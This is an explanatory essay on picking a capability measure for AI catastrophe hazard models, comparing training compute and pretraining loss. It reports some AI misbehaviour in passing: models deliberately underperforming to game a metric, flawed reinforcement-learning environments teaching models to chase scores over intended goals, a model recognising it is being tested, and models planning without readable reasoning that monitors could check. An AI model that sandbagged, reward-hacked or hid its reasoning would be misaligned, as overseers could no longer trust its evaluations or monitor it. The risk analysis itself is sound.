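# Choosing a capability covariate for AI hazard models

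## What a hazard model is and what it needs from a capability measure

A hazard model describes statistically how often an event happens and what makes it more or less frequent. Medical researchers fit such models to patient deaths, and engineers fit them to machine breakdowns. In AI risk research, the event is a catastrophe that an AI system causes, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The model gives the chance of that event per month, or per task, for a system of a given capability.

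Hazard models depend on hazard-relevant capability, meaning whatever a system can do that bears on causing the catastrophe in question. Nobody observes this directly, so analysts use a measurable proxy, such as the computing power used in training, how well a model predicts unseen text, a combined score on many benchmarks, the length of task a model can finish, or results on tests for dangerous skills. Analysts who agree about everything else can still estimate different hazards because they chose different proxies.

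### Hazard, exposure and the simplest formula

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard. In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the hazard stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months, which adds up to 0.12. The chance that a catastrophe happens in that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

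To estimate a rate, an analyst needs a count of events and the exposure, which is the amount of system time or use over which an event could have occurred and somebody was watching for it. Raw counts leave out exposure. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index for a rise in reported AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI use also grew, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, finds that it grew substantially faster than incidents, though on noisy indices. If that is right, incidents per unit of use fell even as reported incidents rose. Exposure also depends on monitoring. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of "zero events" how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Months in which an AI agent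 ran with nobody checking its logs are likewise weak evidence about quiet misbehaviour.

A covariate is a measured property of a system on which the analyst lets the estimated hazard depend. With a single covariate x, the simplest useful model is

h(x) = h0 · exp(bx)

Here h0 is the hazard of a system at x = 0, and b is the slope. Each one-unit rise in x multiplies the hazard by e^b. Suppose h0 is 0.001 a month and b is 0.69, so that e^b is about 2. Systems at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 then have hazards of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008 a month. Over a year of operation, the risk is about 1.2 percent at x = 0 and about 9 percent at x = 3. The value of b depends on the scale of x. If x counts tenfold increases in training compute, b is the effect of a tenfold increase, and the same value can't be used in a model where x is a benchmark score.

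The observed range is the set of covariate values at which there is real exposure. There is always little exposure at the upper end, because the most capable systems are the newest and have been in use for the least time.

### What a record without catastrophes shows

If the hazard is constant at λ a month, the chance of T months with no event is e^(−λT). When λT is 3, that chance is about 5 percent. Any hazard above 3/T would have produced at least one event with a probability of 95 percent or more, so statisticians take 3/T as the 95 percent upper limit. James Hanley's table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, gives 3.00 for this one-sided limit and 3.69 for the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval. Doctors use the same rule with patients in place of months. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues,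 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a serious complication in a procedure, because after n operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

The rule requires large amounts of exposure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that RAND Corporation researchers used the same formula, with T in miles, to calculate that self-driving cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

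AI is in a worse position. A year without a catastrophe limits the monthly hazard from all systems together only to 3/12, or 0.25. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a cap on existential risk of about 1 percent per company per month. To support that figure from a clean record alone, a company would need 300 months of exposure, or 25 years. Counting every copy of a model separately does not help. A thousand copies running for a year supply 12,000 system-months and lower the limit to 0.00025 per copy per month, but the limit for all thousand together is still 0.25 per month.

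The bound also holds only for systems like those that produced the record. One contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in a December 2025 thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the condition under which all past evidence stays relevant "invariance of everything". AI developers replace their systems every few months, so the condition fails almost at once unless somebody can say which differences matter. The covariate is meant to capture those differences. A new system counts as similar to the old ones if its reading falls where the exposure is. If its reading is d units higher, the log-linear formula multiplies the old limit by exp(bd). With the slope of 0.69 above, a system two units beyond the record has a limit four times as high. All of this depends on having the right x and b.

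There are no catastrophes on record from which to estimate b, so it has to come from lesser incidents, expert judgement or assumption. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), how far one can extrapolate from small deviations to serious loss of control is an open research question.

### Gan's takeoff models

In October and November 2026 the economist Li Gan published four linked papers that together give a complete example of a current AI hazard model. They cover a "takeoff period" between two milestones borrowed from the AI Futures Project. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan writes capability as F, an index that equals 0 when the first milestone is reached and 1 when the second is. Without regulation, F takes 18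 months to rise from 0 to 1.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the hazard along this path as 0.381 · exp(2.197F) per unit of capability gained. This is the log-linear formula with F as the covariate. Since e^2.197 is about 9, the hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold from the bottom of the index to the top. The total hazard over the whole index is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

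Both parameters come from judgement, and Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". The 75 percent that fixes h0 is a figure the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". Gan also cites much lower figures, from forecasters who give 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Using 25 percent instead of 75 lowers h0 from 0.381 to about 0.08 and doesn't change b. The slope, b, comes from a separate assumption that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the index. Under an exponential curve, the hazard in the upper half is e^(b/2) times that in the lower half, so a three-to-one split makes e^(b/2) equal to 3 and b equal to 2.197. If Gan had assumed 60 percent in the upper half, hazard would rise by a factor of 2.25 across the index, and at 90 percent it would rise by a factor of 81.

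The models separate two ways in which danger accrues. State hazard comes from keeping a system in operation at some level of capability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from the move to a stronger system, which nobody yet understands, and it builds up with every unit of capability gained. Gan combines them as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · pace] · e^(−S)

where h(F) is state hazard, k(F) is step hazard, "pace" is capability gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause step hazard stops and state hazard continues. Slower development spreads the same climb over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves the total of step hazard unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, had earlier drawn a similar line between risk that depends on the level of technology and risk that depends on its rate of change. They showed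 that if only the level matters, and the danger eventually fades, faster progress lowers the total risk because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario the effect is visible in a case where safety research achieves nothing: a rule that slows development by limiting research compute then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The unit of exposure also changes the slope. In the scenario, hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold. Hazard per month rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, a factor of about 255, because the pace of progress also increases 28-fold. (A monthly rate can exceed 1; a rate of 1.20 held for a month means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within that month.) Fitting the log-linear formula to the same scenario would therefore give a b of about 5.5 using monthly figures, but 2.2 using figures per unit of capability. Step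 hazard also needs a more informative covariate. To assign risk to each unit gained, an analyst has to know that a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large a gain as one from 0.7 to 0.8, and a measure that only ranks systems doesn't show this.

The models provide no way to measure F. The ends of the index are milestones described in words, and an assumed equation for the speed of research sets the values between them. For example, the equation puts a lab at full speed at 0.5 after about 15 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) places a rival country at −0.058, just short of the Automated Coder, based on an assumed lag of six months. The papers can still compare policies within a scenario, which is their purpose, but nobody can take an actual model, look up its F and read off a hazard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also lacks a measure. It defines risk through the gap between AI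 capability and society's capacity for control, but acknowledges that "no common scale is calibrated here". The AI Futures Project names something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score fitted from many benchmarks, as a candidate measure of capability. It also warns that companies might game the metric, for example by having their models underperform on purpose.

### The ideal condition

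If an analyst knew the best possible covariate x for a system, no other fact z about the system, such as its developer, training method or release date, would change the hazard. In symbols, h(t | x, z) = h(t | x).

Gan's equation shows how demanding this condition is, because hazard in it depends on the pace of progress and safety knowledge as well as on F. At the fitted rate of learning, an extra year of safety research multiplies later hazard by 0.36. Two labs with identical capability can therefore differ almost threefold in hazard, and even a perfect measure of capability would miss the difference. An analyst can add covariates, but the condition then applies to the whole set.

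Medicine has faced the same problem for decades. Drug trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they can measure sooner. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) sets out what would justify the substitution. The main requirement is that the rate of the true outcome, given the history of the surrogate, does not depend on which treatment the patient received. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, since otherwise a useless measurement could qualify.

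Most failures of the main requirement come from treatments that also affect the outcome in ways the surrogate doesn't capture. A cancer drug may shrink tumours but also poison patients, and tumour size doesn't reflect the poisoning. For this reason Prentice tied each surrogate to a particular set of treatments. He thought blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and pointed to a large heart-disease trial in which blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol differed between the groups but deaths did not differ as expected.

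For AI, the method of building a system corresponds to the treatment, the capability reading to the surrogate, and the catastrophe to the true outcome. A new training method that makes systems more dangerous without changing the reading is like the poisonous drug. Prentice proposed a way to check a surrogate against data. In a breast-cancer screening trial that uses advanced cancer as the surrogate for death, the check is whether screened and unscreened women with the same diagnosis still die at different rates. Researchers can't run this check for AI because there are no catastrophes to count. The nearest available check is whether systems with the same reading still differ in their rate of lesser incidents by developer, method or date. Prentice held that data would not be enough in any case and that researchers would typically also need an argument from mechanism, which for AI they have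 to rely on most.

Later writers have found his standard too strict to apply literally. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "very high, and probably unrealistic", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes it as important in concept but of limited use in practice. No AI measure will meet it either, but it still helps in deciding what to require of a measure that falls short.

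### Five tests for a candidate measure

The most basic requirement is that the measure tracks the hazard. Systems with higher scores should have higher hazards, and systems with equal scores should have roughly equal hazards, however their developers built them. A measure may meet only one of these conditions. For example, hazard may rise steadily with the score on average but still differ widely among systems with the same score.

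The ideal condition concerns the true value of x, but analysts only have a measurement of it. The difference between the two is measurement error. When this error is random, it tends to pull the estimated b toward zero, which makes capability look less dangerous than it is. Analysts can correct for error of known size, so the measure's error must be known. A noisy measure with well-documented error may therefore be better than a seemingly precise one whose error nobody has studied.

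A capability measure must keep the same meaning over time. This follows from Prentice's requirement that a surrogate bear "precisely the same relationship" to the outcome under every treatment. Treatments in medicine stay fixed during a trial, but AI developers change theirs continually, so a score from 2024 may represent more or less hazard-relevant capability than the same score in 2026. This proxy drift is damaging because a hazard model has to pool exposure across years to have a useful amount.

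State hazard begins with the first month of use, so a capability measure must be available before deployment to inform the decision to deploy, just as a surrogate endpoint is useful because it can be measured before deaths occur. Step hazard requires the measure even earlier, since some of the danger arises while the developer is building the stronger system. A forecast made before training starts would be more useful than an exact reading afterwards.

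Finally, the measure must be able to register systems more capable than today's. The 3/T bound applies inside the observed range, so a reading is most valuable when it shows that a new system lies outside that range. A test on which today's best models already score close to full marks cannot show this. The next system would get nearly the same score however much stronger it was. It would then appear to be in range and to share its predecessors' clean record, and the hazard would look bounded when it is not.

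## The case for training compute or pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Both are available before anyone can test the finished model, because they describe its training rather than its performance on tasks. Most objections to them arise for the same reason.

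### Counting operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N then covers only that fraction. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its count is about 3.3 × 10^24.

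Someone who knows neither N nor D can estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 percent of that in practice. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the figure for Llama.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the case for regulating by training compute. Capability generally rises with compute, developers can estimate compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity. The paper recommends compute as a first filter for selecting models for closer examination, but advises against using it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

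Compute is available early enough to inform a hazard model's estimate of step hazard, the danger that comes with building a stronger system. It also has no ceiling, since a run ten times larger always gives a reading ten times larger. Analysts normally use its logarithm, which makes moderate errors tolerable. If hazard doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, overestimating compute by a factor of two overstates the hazard by only 23 percent.

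### The legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The resulting duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

American law has mostly used a threshold ten times higher. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

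The current dispute is over whether a threshold of 10^26 training operations is too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. McCandlish added that the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a 10^25 threshold because of the cost to smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models take about 10^27.

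Sacks was speaking of leading models in general, so both men may be right. If so, models of similar standing differ more than tenfold in training compute. The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check the compute count. McCandlish said people had generally overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs, and that labs keep the numbers secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders can infer the size of a company's whole computing fleet from its chips and power bills, but not how much of it went into one model, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers.

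According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which covers Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Compute would remain perhaps the most important input to AI research, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data rather than the final run.

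### How capability rises without more training compute

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI bases on benchmarks, show how loosely training compute and capability are connected. Llama 3.1 405B scores 129.0. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, scores 133.1 and used about a twelfth of the training compute. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cautious conclusion is that DeepSeek-V3 is at least as capable. Yet its training compute is below the European threshold, while Llama's is well above it. Better algorithms and data allow newer models to match older ones with less compute.

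Distillation is a second route, in which a developer trains a small model on text that a larger one has written. The small model's compute count leaves out the larger model's training. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and an ECI of 131.0, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, a large part of them synthetic. Its training took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a fortieth of Llama's total. A distilled model may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, but even a generous allowance for this leaves a large gap between compute and capability.

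Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the developer rewards the model for correct answers or completed tasks. DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3's base model into DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. The company reported about 147,000 chip-hours for this work, compared with 2.8 million for V3. The ECI rose from 133.1 to 139.7, and this time the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. But the extra 5 percent of compute adds only about 0.02 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so a hazard model with compute as its covariate would treat V3 and R1 as practically the same system.

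Reasoning models also perform better when they have longer to work on each question. Training compute does not include this computation, which happens when the model is used and can vary between customers of the same model.

These effects can even result in a more capable model having used less training compute. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI publishes neither figure, so the estimate depends on indirect evidence. Epoch's explanation was that, at the time, reinforcement learning on a smaller base model brought more improvement per dollar than another very large pretraining run. It expected the reversal to be temporary. GPT-4.5 has an ECI of 137.6 and GPT-5 has 150.0. If the estimate is right, a hazard model using compute would have assigned the lower hazard to the more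 capable system.

### Effective compute

The standard reply is to replace physical compute with effective compute, the amount that an older, fixed method would have needed to reach the same result. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given performance, a model built with it has twice as much effective compute as physical compute.

The conversion requires a rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the reference method dates from 2024, a model trained in 2026 with 5 × 10^25 operations benefits from 24 months of progress, or three halvings. Its effective compute is therefore 2³, or 8, times its physical compute, which is 4 × 10^26 operations. This is four times California's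 threshold of 10^26, although the model's physical compute is below the threshold.

The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the same model has about 1.6 × 10^26 effective operations, and at 5 months it has about 1.4 × 10^27. After two years of progress, the uncertainty is therefore nearly tenfold, much larger than the likely error in a developer's own count of physical operations. The estimate also covers only the period before reasoning models, and 机器之心 cites Kaplan's view that algorithms have driven most of the capability gains of the past few years. The rate of progress differs with scale, too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones.

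Companies once used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test their models again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required new evaluations at every doubling. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase. The companies wanted to catch a dangerous ability before it grew far beyond the level measured in the last test. If hazard doubles with each tenfold increase in effective compute, it rises by about half between tests at fourfold intervals.

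The companies have since moved away from these triggers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the multiples out of their 2025 revisions. Anthropic's original policy also required tests every three months to cover fine-tuning and better tools, which can raise capability without much new training. The October 2024 version kept the factor of four and lengthened the interval to six months, and the February 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months.

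Effective compute is also difficult to define, because analysts need a measure of whether two models have reached "the same result". For language models, this measure has usually been pretraining loss. Effective compute defined this way is pretraining loss expressed in different units. It accounts for better algorithms and data in pretraining, but not for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

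### What pretraining loss measures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the actual tokens in a test set. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate".

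Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three successive positions. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model reaches this on real text because some of what people write is unpredictable.

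Developers can forecast loss, unlike benchmark scores. Under a fixed training method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and a few small runs are enough to fit the curve. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. An analyst can use such a forecast as the covariate value for a model that doesn't exist yet.

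### OpenAI's case and its data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict or compress a very large body of data. Progress in that process should then be the best guide to progress in AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that competing laboratories set common limits using loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

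机器之心 reports his practical reasons for using loss. Loss summarises broad ability in a single number and saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks. It may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has written a test for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage that may carry its own dangers.

OpenAI supported the proposal with figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 is at 0.732. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 percent chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra gives it 47 percent. OpenAI reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics started at a loss of around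 0.76, even though the difference in probability looks modest. It expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

That expectation is an extrapolation, because a loss value doesn't by itself show which abilities a model has. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The shape of the curve from loss to hazard is therefore unknown. The log-linear formula assumes that a fall from 0.91 to 0.86 multiplies hazard by as much as a fall from 0.76 to 0.71, but OpenAI's account of what happened near 0.76 gives reason to doubt this.

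### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The second line covers only about nine months, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

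One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on pretraining work it had put off. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had neglected pretraining for that long, it would have had a stock of known improvements and could have lowered its loss quickly by applying them together. In that case, part of the 2026 rate is temporary, and extending the steep line through 2027 would overstate progress.

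Anthropic's figures give some support to this. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. The yearly rates of decline over these three intervals are about 0.018, 0.025 and 0.043. The decline accelerated less sharply than OpenAI's, and Anthropic's loss never stayed flat for three years. The last rate may be inflated because it compares a released model with one that is still internal. METR likewise found Anthropic's acceleration less clear and, according to Techkoll, thinks OpenAI's flat earlier record may explain part of the difference.

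Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's 0.225 therefore can't be read as a better result than OpenAI's 0.732.

Readings within one company can also shift for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the passage into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, its loss rises to 1.00 per token. Dividing by the number of characters instead avoids this problem, but it isn't clear that OpenAI did this for its chart. The flat part of the curve could therefore hide a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The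 philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

Ord also objected that the test data consist of code, on which recent models train more heavily. Evidence from outside the two companies suggests that the choice of text matters little, at least for open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open models on code, web text and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly.

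### Kaplan's reply

In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and thinks it reflects capability far better than total compute does. But he objects to using loss as the basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The best illustration is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 from April 2025. Their losses are nearly the same, at 0.904 and 0.902, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. These scores come from Kaplan's article and are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, though some commentary, such as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), repeats them without naming the scale. On Epoch's public ECI, the scores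 are 128.8 and 147.1, so the gap is 18 points instead of 22, which doesn't change the conclusion. Epoch reports that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that pace an 18-point gap represents about 16 months of progress.

The table gives the loss and AECI figures that 机器之心 takes from Kaplan's article, with Epoch AI's public scores beside them. The GPT and Claude models' losses are on different scales.

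| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but a much lower capability score. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Capability also differs at the same loss within one family, since the scores of the three Claude models rise by more than 10 points while their loss stays constant.

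Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. Epoch AI observes that several changes happened within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and models that write out their reasoning. The table can't separate their effects. This hardly matters for choosing a covariate, because pretraining loss leaves out all of these changes.

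The move to reasoning models happened only once, so loss may work better as a covariate among the models that came after it. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to the loss of the base model and the release date, which together explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, the ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95 percent range: 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year at the open frontier. A cap on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain. Developers would also put more effort into everything the cap didn't restrict.

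Loss and AECI are more closely related in Anthropic's recent models. Between Fable 5 and the November internal model, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. There are still exceptions. For example, an internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than the released Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 versus 177.4). Almost everything at a laboratory improves with time, so a close relationship over five months may reflect other improvements as much as pretraining.

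Kaplan's second objection is that a developer under a limit could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, according to 机器之心, it could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data drift away from what the model is used to. These changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. To lower its score on a general capability index, by contrast, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors could detect a lie more easily. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have any level of ability.

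How much this objection matters depends on how the loss figure is used. A company that records loss only for its own research has no reason to cheat. Once a hazard estimate helps decide whether the company may train or deploy a model, it has an incentive to cheat, always in the direction of making the system look weaker. Outside evaluators who ran the measurement themselves on a fixed protocol could catch some of the tricks, though probably not those used during training.

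The third objection mainly concerns safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, Kaplan expects that laboratories would turn to smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it rewards its models. A flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

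Kaplan also compared four models that went through the later stages of training together. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with larger and stronger pretraining behaved better. Four models is a small sample, and he concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good score.

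If he is right, loss has the defect Prentice warned about in surrogate endpoints, because the training method would affect the hazard in ways that loss doesn't capture. Two models with the same loss would differ in hazard both because one is more capable and because it is more likely to misbehave. Adding a capability index to the hazard model would correct for the first difference but not the second.

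However, a model with strong pretraining could do more of its planning where nobody can read it. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this concern. He answers that the models used as monitors improve with pretraining too, and judges a cap on pretraining alone to be the greater risk. Either way, OpenAI's finding is an argument for keeping loss in a hazard model, since loss may carry information about oversight that a general capability score lacks.

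Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for research on AI capabilities.

### What each measure registers

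Training compute reflects the size of a training effort but not its efficiency. Pretraining loss reflects both, as long as the efficiency gains are in pretraining. Loss is therefore the better choice for comparing base models from one developer, but compute is easier to use across developers because their loss figures are on different scales.

Unlike pretraining loss, training compute can account for reinforcement learning. If the count includes that stage, as California's does, it rises when a developer uses more compute there. The rise was negligible for DeepSeek-R1. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, which roughly doubles the count and does not change the pretraining loss. However, a doubling adds only 0.3 on the logarithmic scale.

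The resulting error in a hazard estimate can be large. Suppose the true hazard doubles with every 10 points of ECI, which makes o3 about 3.6 times as hazardous as GPT-4o. A hazard model that uses loss would assign both systems the same hazard, somewhere between the two true values and closer to the value for the system with more exposure. If GPT-4o contributed most of the exposure, the estimate would be nearly right for GPT-4o but less than a third of the true value for o3.

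Training compute and pretraining loss are both available in time for the decision to start training. They are less useful for state hazard, which depends on the system people use, after reinforcement learning and with whatever tools and reasoning time it has. By then the pretraining loss is months old and the count of training compute is final, but the system's abilities may have changed several times since.

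## The case for a general benchmark index

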